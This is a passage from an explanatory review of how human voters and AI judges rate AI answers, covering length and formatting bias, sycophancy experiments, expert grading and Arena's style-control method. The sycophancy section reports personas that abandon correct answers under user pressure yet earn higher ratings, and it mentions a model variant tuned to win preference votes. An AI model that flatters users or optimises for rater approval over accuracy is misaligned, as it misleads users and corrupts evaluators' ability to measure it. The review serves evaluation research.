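A positive β means that voters tended to choose the answer with more of the feature, after accounting for the strengths of the two systems. β was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. In an otherwise even contest, an advantage of one unit in the normalised difference in citations would give an answer about a 55% chance of winning. The β for length was lower, at 0.156, when voters wanted a simple fact, which suggests that they don't reward length indiscriminately.

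Miroyan and colleagues then used an AI system to read the cited pages in about 800 conversations and classify each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Voters favoured supporting citations (β = 0.285) and irrelevant ones (β = 0.273) about equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. If voters had been following the links, they should have favoured supporting citations more than irrelevant ones.

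Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many citations may also cover more ground, which could account for part of both figures. Voters also knew better than any outsider what they wanted from their own questions. In a check of 100 votes, expert annotators agreed with the voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, against 50% by chance. The pattern still fits Wu and Aji's finding that raters responded much more to the visible amount of content than to whether it was sound.

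### Ratings of flattering answers

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, includes agreeing with users, praising them and giving way when they object. Users tend to like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones, in which participants rated the quality of a flattering system's responses 9% higher than a non-flattering system's. They also trusted the flattering system more, including its competence, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

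In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both accuracy and approval. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The "objective" persona was told to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful. A mildly flattering persona voiced disagreement very gently, and a strongly flattering one put agreement ahead of accuracy. The fourth had no special instructions. All four scored 53 to 54% on a general knowledge test, so the instructions had not changed the model's knowledge. But their accuracy diverged sharply on a second test, in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

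Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. Participants rated the AI on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher each persona was rated than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
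| No instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The persona that was most accurate under pressure received the lowest ratings. Participants also trusted it 0.52 points less than the persona without instructions. In a separate study, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the personas. The quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between personas, but an AI system graded the drafts, and the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

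The study shows that people can give a less reliable assistant higher approval ratings than a more reliable one. It doesn't show that they prefer wrong answers to right ones, because the policy questions had no correct answer and the participants never saw the accuracy test. The instructions also changed warmth and tone along with agreement, so participants may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

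More flattery does not always earn higher ratings. The strongly flattering persona did no better than the one without instructions, which already affirmed users in 78% of its replies on a test of social situations. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people evaluate replies about personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from critical to neutral or mildly affirming replies, then fell for plainly flattering ones. In most conditions, even perceived warmth declined at the most flattering end of the scale. Participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) gave a reason. Some liked an AI that complimented them and acknowledged their views, but others distrusted an AI that always agreed, and one participant compared it to a "yes man". Raters seem to discount flattery when they recognise it. Mild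 affirmation is harder to recognise as flattery and closer to how models behave by default.

### Expert comparisons of professional work

Most of the raters so far were non-specialists who spent minutes on each answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used specialists. The study gave AI models 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts in each occupation compared the results with a human professional's work, without labels to show who had made what, and took over an hour on average for each comparison.

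Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with experts judging 47.6% of its work as good as the human's or better. It did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 led on plain text and Claude on every other file type. According to the experts' written reasons, GPT-5 lost to the human mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude most often lost because it had not fully followed the instructions.

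Presentation also affected the scores that careful experts gave. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and inspect its page layouts, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, and the stray black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared. Some of the gain may have come from better content, because the prompt also asked for correctness and the researchers gave the model other technical help at the same time.

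The experts were judging the whole product, and text running off a slide is a real fault, so this was not a grading error. Their written reasons also show that they noticed both kinds of fault. Even so, the model that did best on accuracy did not come first. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, because experts could have guessed which model they were grading. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

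### Whether expertise, time or payment protects raters

Expertise seems to help, but the evidence is limited. Wu and Aji's experts penalised major factual errors much more than the crowdworkers did, but they qualified as experts only by holding at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and they judged just 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. They also spent about two minutes on each one, while the crowdworkers could submit after 20 seconds, so the difference might reflect greater care as well as greater knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at spotting wrong answers in it. However, self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, and few of their participants were likely to be specialists.

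Even with an hour of grading, two experts in *GDPval* agreed on the comparison only 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement may reflect legitimate differences in taste, and nobody counted the factual errors the experts missed. The study therefore can't show whether grading for that long keeps experts from mistaking a confident tone for accuracy.

Decent pay alone does not guarantee reliable ratings. Hosking and colleagues paid a median of over £13 an hour and told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, yet the raters missed most of the factual errors. They almost always caught the mismatched answers, so inattention alone does not explain the misses. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on annotations, screened the crowdworkers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% passed the check, which was meant to be simple.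 Neither study compared pay rates for the same work, so the effect of higher pay remains unknown.

Directing raters to errors has mixed results. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who first went through the list of errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of raters who had not seen it. But they could only account for the errors they had found, and Wu and Aji's crowdworkers were still not good at checking facts when asked only about accuracy.

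No study here randomly assigned some raters more time or higher pay, and none compared specialists with non-specialists on answers that differed only in tone. Such an experiment would need current models' answers with known errors, each written in an assertive and a cautious version that make the same claims.

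## Do AI judges make the same mistake?

AI judges can grade far more answers than people can, but without a correct answer to compare against, they can fail in much the same ways as human raters. A judge may miss an error, or it may notice the error but give it less weight than a pleasing style. These two faults need different remedies, and the early experiments did not separate them.

### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

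Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated test of chat models, is a typical example. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes its procedure. The judge receives written instructions, one of 500 questions, the tested model's answer and an answer from a fixed baseline model (an early GPT-4). It first writes its own answer, then compares the two answers step by step and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It repeats the comparison with the two answers in reverse order, because some judges favour whichever comes first. A Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a score, the tested model's win rate against the baseline.

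The judge uses its own answer as the answer key. If that answer is wrong, a correct response that contradicts it may lose.

Instructions usually list several criteria, such as correctness and style, but not how much each should count. The judge has to supply these weights, which are the *a* and *b* of the two-term model. Feuer and colleagues call a preference explicit if it comes from the instructions and implicit if the judge brings it to the task. They point out that no judge can choose between two answers without some preference of its own.

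### The alteration experiments

To measure the implicit weights, Feuer and colleagues asked the judge for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on five criteria, which they did not rank. They then correlated the models' overall scores with their scores on each criterion. Averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

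In a second test, the researchers took the answers of the top-scoring model, a small open model built on Llama 3, and made four altered versions of each. For one version, they changed one important fact by hand to make it wrong, for example by turning a claim that something always holds into a claim that it never does. GPT-4o mini, which also served as the judge, wrote the other three versions, with instructions to leave every factual claim in place.

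| Change made to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording with no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

The drops are relative to the original score, so if the original answers had won half of their comparisons, the versions with a wrong fact would have won 43.5% and the sarcastic versions 2%.

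### Whether the alterations were comparable

The 13% and 96% figures come from changes of different sizes. The wrong fact altered one claim, while the sarcasm ran through the whole answer. Being obnoxious to users is also a real fault, and a human rater might well penalize it heavily. A fairer test would compare one wrong fact with one rude sentence, or a sarcastic rewrite with an answer that is wrong throughout.

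The table also shows that the judge did not lower the score more for every change of manner than for an error. The repetitive version changed the wording of the entire answer, yet its score fell less than the score of the version with a single wrong fact.

The loss for short answers is better evidence of a preference for manner, because the compressed answers were supposed to keep all their facts. Some of that loss may still be reasonable, since completeness was one of the five criteria and compression can remove explanation without removing a claim.

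The figures also don't show whether the judge missed the errors or noticed them but gave them little weight. A 13% fall could mean that the judge noticed about one error in eight and always ruled against the answer when it did, or that it noticed every error but rarely changed its verdict because of one.

The correlation of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares whole models, ranging from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. Almost any good quality will increase across that range, which helps to explain why correctness also had a correlation of 0.88. The judge gave the style scores under the same instructions as the overall verdict, so a good overall impression could have raised the style score. The correlation shows that the judge barely distinguished "better style" from "better answer", but not which judgment influenced the other.

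Feuer and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's carefully filtered questions with questions from non-technical internet forums, such as one where people ask historians for explanations. The ranking of models hardly changed. This fits the idea that the judge responded to qualities an answer can have on any subject, but the ranking could also have stayed stable because a model that is better at one subject is often better at others.

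All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the altered answers came from one model and were scored by one judge. The experiments showed that an AI judge could give an answer nearly the same score despite a serious error. They did not establish how much weight AI judges in general give to manner relative to accuracy, and they are weak evidence about the judges of 2026.

### Markdown and length in newer judges

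Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, avoided the problem of unequal changes by keeping the content the same. He had an AI model answer 50 questions in two forms, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the code that chat programs display as headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judges compared the two forms in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the right verdict. He measured the preference as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown always won.

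Headings can make an answer easier to read, so he also checked whether people share the preference. For 30 of the answers, two people chose between the two forms.

| Grader | Preference for markdown, all pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | −0.12 |
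| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | −0.04 |
| Two people | – | 57% | – |

The human figure is weak evidence. It comes from two people, one of them Soumik himself. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on barely more than half of the pairs. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be as high as 70%, which would still be well below the two Gemini models but close to Llama.

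Part of the preference may also be justified. It was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where Claude chose markdown every time, and weakest for creative writing, where Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. Soumik accepts that headings and lists may be more useful in a technical answer than in a story.

The last column of the table shows the results of a length test, in which the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts. Three judges preferred the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the short one. When Soumik instead cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, all five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. So only some judges prefer length for its own sake, and even they can tell when a short answer has left something out.

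These tests don't require a judge to choose between style and accuracy. When two answers have the same content, a judge that prefers markdown breaks what should be a tie, but it doesn't choose a wrong answer over a right one. Soumik's results on LLMBar are more relevant because each pair in that collection contains a clearly better answer and a worse one with some superficial attraction. With a minimal prompt, judges were right on 66.5% (Llama) to 83.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of 200 pairs, so the attractive but worse answer fooled even the best judge about one time in six.

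The judge with the strongest preference for markdown was also the most accurate on LLMBar, while GPT-4o, which had almost no such preference, scored 73.4%. Five judges are too few to establish a pattern, but the results suggest that a preference for tidy formatting is a poor guide to how often a judge will be misled. Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025, and their developers have since released newer models, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

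### What judges notice and what they give weight to

The weights that Cao and colleagues fitted to 21 judges help to separate the two faults that the alteration experiments did not distinguish. Cao and colleagues distinguish perception, how a judge compares two responses on a single attribute, from prioritisation, which the weights describe. They used 182.7 million requests, asking about each of the 87 attributes separately and in both orders.

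In one example, 19 AI judges compared two home exercise plans. All of them found plan B more specific, and the 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found plan A more insightful, but the 19 split 8 to 11 over which plan was better. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges agreed on every attribute they could compare, with at least 20 attributes in each case, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern in a small study of 23 cases, agreeing on 92% of attribute comparisons but only 62% of overall choices.

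AI judges give final-answer correctness and factual accuracy more weight than most other attributes, with both in the top quarter, but they often disagree about which response is correct. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on final-answer correctness in 66.0% of comparisons, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. They agreed about as rarely on factual accuracy, and contradicted each other on it in 35.8% of comparisons. If one response really was more accurate each time they contradicted each other, one of the two judges must have been wrong, so the average judge was wrong about factual accuracy in at least about 18% of the comparisons where the two picked different winners.

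That calculation applies only to pairs on which the judges disagreed overall, and these are probably harder than most. The fitted weights can also mislead, because a judge that prefers a response for its style may afterwards describe it as more accurate. The weight on accuracy would then be large even though style determined the preference. This is the halo effect from the two-term model.

Cao and colleagues also tested how much of the problem comes from the weights. They kept each judge's attribute verdicts and fitted new weights to the reference labels in 17 collections of response pairs, most of them labelled by human or AI preference. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Poorly chosen weights therefore explain some of the disagreement. Some of the remaining 28% must come from wrong or incomplete attribute verdicts,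 and some from the labels, since preferences vary from person to person.

The right weights also depend on whose preferences the judge is supposed to predict. In one of the collections, Nectar, longer responses tended to be preferred, while in another, PPE Best-of-K, they tended to be rejected. A judge that always favors longer responses will agree more with Nectar's labels and less with PPE Best-of-K's.

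### A law exam marked by GPT-4o

Professional writing is a harder test because a text can follow all the conventions of its field and still contain errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports on three AI models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on an invented case. The official examiners marked the models' work by the usual standards, and none of the models passed this part.

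GPT-4o also marked the judgments, using eight criteria taken from the examiners' documents. Substance earned up to 60 of the 100 points, with 30 for citing laws that exist and apply and 30 for connecting the facts into a sound argument. Structure earned up to 20 points, and wording and language up to 20. Although these instructions gave accuracy the largest weight, Karp and colleagues report that GPT-4o's evaluations often differed from the examiners'.

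The weaknesses that Karp and colleagues list in the models include invented content, wrong citations of the law and poor argument. A marker needs legal knowledge to see any of these, whereas anyone can see that a text reads like a judgment. The paper describes sending GPT-4o the instructions and the candidate's text, but mentions no model solution. Fluent legal prose may have concealed the errors from GPT-4o, but a difference in marks is not enough to show this, because a marker that is lenient about everything would also diverge from the examiners. The sample is also small, with three models and one case, and GPT-4o was already an ageing model.

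### Halo in AI judges and trained people

Sunkavalli's essay audit compares AI judges with people more directly. Besides the 977 Brazilian essays, it covers 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already marked. Twelve AI judges from four companies each scored every essay three times, except for one judge that became unavailable before the English essays. Sunkavalli fixed his hypotheses and methods before collecting any data, so he could not later choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

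Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation left between sub-scores after a statistical model had allowed for the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. He had planned to compare the AI judges' halo on the Brazilian essays with human raters' halo on two sets of English essays. The judges averaged .264 and the people .148. The gap of .116 narrowly exceeded the .10 he had set in advance as the threshold for excess halo. However, the judges and the people scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. The human raters also differed widely, since those of one set had almost no halo and those of the other had .26, about the same as the judges.

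He then had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and he put people and judges into a single statistical model. The result reversed:

| English essays | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people on either set. This comparison is better than the first because everyone marked the same work. But Sunkavalli added it in response to a reviewer after seeing the first result, and he admits that he might not have run it if that result had gone the other way. The measure is also unstable. The same human raters had a halo of .00 to .26 when the statistical model included only people, and .36 to .59 when it also included the judges. Sunkavalli calls the matter unresolved,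 and a fair reading is that he found no credible sign of more halo in AI judges than in trained people.

The audit bears indirectly on accuracy, because its criteria are aspects of good writing and the essays came from students. It can show whether a judge fails to distinguish between several qualities, but not whether a confident tone leads a judge to overlook a false statement.

### Judges that receive the correct answer

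A reference answer is a known correct answer that the judge receives along with the question and the answer to be graded. The judge then only has to decide whether the two answers agree, instead of working out the correct answer itself.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested judges under these easier conditions. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Ten recent models then classified each answer as correct or incorrect. Each model used three prompts of different lengths and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 designs. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the worst design scored 92.7%.

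Every judge was given the verified answer, so the 96.5% figure measures how well judges check an answer against a key, not whether they could identify correct answers to such questions without one.

The figure is also flattering because most of the labels came from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the designs gave the same verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated it as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 cases, and they decided the other 47 by hand. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore have counted as a correct verdict.

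An accuracy of 96.5% on the 600 cases leaves 21 errors per design. None of them can fall on the 429 cases where the verdict was unanimous. On the other 124 cases that consensus settled, at most a tenth of the designs could disagree with the label, which allows up to 12.4 errors per design. The remaining 8.6 or more must fall on the 47 cases that the researchers labelled, the only ones where the label did not depend on the judges. The judges therefore got at least 18% of those 47 wrong. These were the most ambiguous cases, and the error rate for all 600 is surely lower.

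The kinds of error also differed, even where accuracy was similar. With the shortest prompt, 81% of the mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct, compared with 52% with the longest prompt. Nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were of this kind, perhaps because it favoured answers from another Google model. Asking for less reasoning did not change accuracy, as one might expect if the task is mostly matching.

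Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not run the same judges without the key, but they cite Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that reference answers reduced judges' failures in mathematics and reasoning. Soumik's results on LLMBar give a rough error rate without a key of 16.5 to 33.5%. His judges were older and his pairs were deliberately misleading, so the gap between those figures and 3.5% overstates the effect of the key alone.

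### When the reference answer is incomplete

Reference answers can also introduce errors. Many questions have several correct answers, and some answers change over time, so a judge that relies on a fixed list may mark a correct answer wrong because it isn't on the list.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured this with short factual questions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. A judge given only the list of reference answers made 71 errors on 624 answers. It rejected a correct answer in 66 of those cases, mostly because the list was incomplete, and accepted a wrong one in the other 5. Reference answers therefore protect well against plausible falsehoods, but partly by making the judge reject correct answers that are not on the list.

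To fix this, Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts any answer matching the list. The judge compares any other answer with a short note on the question, which an AI model writes after searching Wikipedia. The model does this without seeing the answer, so a persuasive answer cannot influence the search. The judge records its decisions on a fixed form, and a program converts the form into a score between 0 and 1.

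They settled the design before testing it on 998 new answers. People looked up the facts for 400 of these and could classify 384 as correct or incorrect. The table gives the results for those 384, weighted to represent the whole sample. A perfect grader would have 0 in both columns.

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average shortfall from 1 for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the wording | 0.010 | 0.821 |
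| AI judge with the reference list | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| AI judge with the list and outside facts | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Giving the judge outside facts more than halved the penalty on correct answers, but the credit given to wrong ones rose from 0.027 to 0.073. Which judge is better depends on which error does more harm. A developer who wants to avoid rewarding falsehoods might prefer the stricter one, without outside facts.

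Both approaches need questions whose answers someone can look up. Arena-Hard-Auto and similar tests consist largely of open-ended requests and have no answer key, so the judge can only compare responses with an answer it writes itself.

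## How far do preference rankings depart from measured capability?

Grading errors matter most when they change which model comes out ahead. Answer-checked benchmarks rank AI models by scoring them against known answers or tests, so they measure capability. Preference rankings rely on people or AI judges who pick the better of two responses, usually without an answer key. If accuracy decided those choices, the two rankings would put models in nearly the same order.

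### Correlations between benchmarks and preferences

Feuer and colleagues compared four rankings of eight leading models from 2024. LiveBench and HELM are benchmarks that score models by checking their answers. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public votes, and Arena-Hard-Auto ranks them by an AI judge's verdicts. The table gives the correlation between each pair of rankings, with a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the correlation and the number of models.

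| Rankings compared | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM (both answer-checked) | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena (both preference) | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

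Rankings agreed less across the two kinds than within each kind, as would be expected if voters and AI judges respond partly to something other than accuracy.

Eight models are enough to show that LiveBench and HELM agree, because the interval for their correlation goes no lower than 0.70, but too few to show how far preferences depart from accuracy. With eight models, a correlation below about 0.71 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level, and all four correlations between a preference ranking and an accuracy benchmark are below that. Their intervals also reach 0.86 or higher, so the true agreement could be strong.

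The choice of models probably lowered the correlations too. Top models differ little in ability, so rankings of them are less likely to match. Adding a few much weaker models would probably raise all six correlations, since every ranking would place them near the bottom. Feuer and colleagues also point out that such correlations can't show which kind of ranking deserves more trust.

Newer comparisons find moderate agreement. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) condensed many benchmark tasks into eight underlying skills and compared the average skill score of 13 models with their Chatbot Arena scores. The rank correlation was 0.73, so each ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Correlations for single tasks varied widely. The correlation was about 0.97 for HotpotQA, a question-answering test, but weak for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The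 HotpotQA correlation was the highest of many, so luck may have inflated it.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark results and human votes for ten new models, each trained by a different AI agent from the same NVIDIA base model. NVIDIA had also trained its own assistant from that base model, so the paper measured benchmark progress as the share of the gap between the two that each new model had closed, taking the median over 12 benchmarks. People then voted on pairs of anonymous answers, at a conference and online.

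Benchmark progress and the human ratings again had a rank correlation of 0.73. This is not a pure comparison of votes with checked answers, because at least two of the 12 benchmarks are chat tests that an AI judge scores. The results for individual benchmarks separate the two types better:

| Benchmark | What it contains | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat requests, scored by an AI judge | 0.95 |
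| Arena-Hard | Chat requests, scored by an AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With only ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance. As in 2024, the two chat tests correlated most strongly with the human ratings, though two benchmarks that check answers correlated almost as strongly.

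### Other reasons for disagreement

A gap between preference and capability rankings does not prove that style misled voters. The model with the best score on AIME 2026 came eighth of ten in the human ratings. It wrote long chains of reasoning, which the voting site hid. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up the length limit and the site had to request a final answer. Voters therefore saw some short or forced answers, and had good reason to prefer those of other models.

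Benchmarks can also penalise conduct. GPQA required a last line of the form "Answer: X", and one of the ten models omitted it from 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute such low scores to the answers' format rather than missing knowledge. A person reading the same answers might have found the right choice in many of them.

Preference rankings don't always agree with each other either. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared Arena's text leaderboard with rankings by an AI judge, which measured every model against a fixed opponent. Averaged over different opponents, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48, which means they put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order. For data that follow a bell curve, this would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.68, the same as between HELM and Chatbot Arena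 in 2024. The two comparisons covered different models, so the match is only suggestive, but the 0.81 found between preference rankings clearly doesn't hold for all of them.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began as a project of the research organisation LMSYS. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how its voting works. A visitor writes a request and receives answers from two models chosen by the site. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

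Arena ranks AI models using Bradley–Terry, a statistical model that predicts each vote from the difference between the two AI models' strengths. Ranking by share of wins would place a model too high if it happened to meet weak opponents.

The formula is easier to work with in log-odds. If A wins with probability *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The same formula then becomes

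log-odds that A beats B = *s*_A − *s*_B

A program searches for the strengths that best fit all the votes, with the same logarithmic penalty used to fit reward models.

Only differences between strengths matter, so a leaderboard's ratings can be centered on any number, such as 1,000. Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, so that a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

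As with reward models, the formula has no term for truth, so winning by length raises *s* as much as winning by being right.

### How style control works

Style control adds terms for visible differences between the two answers. For length, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) uses a normalised difference:

*d* = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. Dividing the difference in token counts by their sum makes *d* depend on the relative lengths of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.333 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. LMSYS applied the same formula to markdown headers, list items and bold passages, then rescaled each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes.

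The new formula is

log-odds that A beats B = ( *s*_A − *s*_B ) + γ₁*d*_length + γ₂*d*_headers + γ₃*d*_lists + γ₄*d*_bold

The program estimates the strengths and the four style coefficients together, with the same penalty as before. The leaderboard then ranks models by the new strengths *s*, which predict the votes between answers with the same length and markdown.

The program can separate length from strength because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose B usually writes more than A, but not on every request. If B wins more often when its answer is much longer than when the two are similar in length, the program attributes the extra wins to length. It estimates a single coefficient from all pairs of models at once, then uses it to correct for the typical difference in length between models, assuming that length has the same effect there.

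A worked example shows the size of the correction. Suppose B beats A in 60% of votes. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the log-odds are 0.405, which is B's lead if length is ignored. B's answers have 600 tokens and A's have 300, so the normalised difference in B's favour is 300 / 900 = 0.333. Take an illustrative length coefficient of 1.5, applied before any rescaling:

| Step | Log-odds | B's share of votes |
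|---|---|---|
| B's lead as observed | 0.405 | 60% |
| Part that length accounts for (1.5 × 0.333) | 0.5 | – |
| B's lead at equal length | −0.095 | 48% |

On the leaderboard's scale, B drops from 70 points ahead of A to 16 points behind. The result depends heavily on the coefficient. In 2024, LMSYS estimated the length coefficient at 0.249 per standard deviation. If 0.333 were exactly one standard deviation, length would account for 0.249 of B's lead, and B would still win about 54% of votes at equal length.

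### The first results in 2024

LMSYS found that length was by far the strongest of the four features, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, the one with a one-standard-deviation advantage in length would win about 56% of votes, while the same advantage in lists would give it less than 51%.

These coefficients depend on what else is in the formula. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold type to 0.056. Long answers tend to have more lists and bold passages, so these coefficients then included part of the effect of length.

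The correction left the top model in place but moved many others. Models could share a rank in this version of the leaderboard.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini tied for sixth place without the two controls, but with both applied, 14 ranks separated the highest of the three from the lowest. On the harder requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

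Controlling only for markdown moved GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus further than controlling only for length, even though length had the larger coefficient. A model's correction depends on both the coefficient and how far the model's habits differ from its opponents', so a weak preference can matter a great deal for a model with unusual formatting. When length is not controlled for, the markdown coefficients absorb part of its effect, so some of the movement comes from length.

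LMSYS had started from the complaint that GPT-4o-mini ranked higher than people's experience suggested, and Claude lower. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini down and Claude up. That makes the correction plausible, but it can't confirm that the new order reflects accuracy, because people's impressions of a model are another form of preference.

### Emoji and tone

An answer's style includes more than lists and headers. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025 by LMArena (the site's name at the time), added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the formula. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the subject of the conversation.

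Tone had a small effect compared with length. Its coefficients ran from −0.043 (negative) to 0.029 (very positive), while the coefficient for length was 0.238. Emoji had almost no effect on votes (−0.004) once the formula included tone, length and markdown. Even so, the combined controls lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes LMArena's statement that the Llama version was a customised model "to optimize for human preference".

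LMArena also counted wins by tone without controlling for other factors. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suggests that some users asked for insults, with requests such as "Roast me", and voted for the models that complied.

LMArena's sample answers show why these percentages are hard to interpret. Its example of a negative tone corrects the user's wording and then gets a riddle wrong, concluding that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. A voter who rejects that answer may dislike the tone or may have noticed the error. The "very negative" example correctly but bluntly tells a user that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. A tone control treats both answers as disadvantaged by their tone, whether or not they are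 right.

### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard built into a chat application. The application occasionally asks users to compare their current model's reply with one from another model, without showing which is which. The left-hand reply won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

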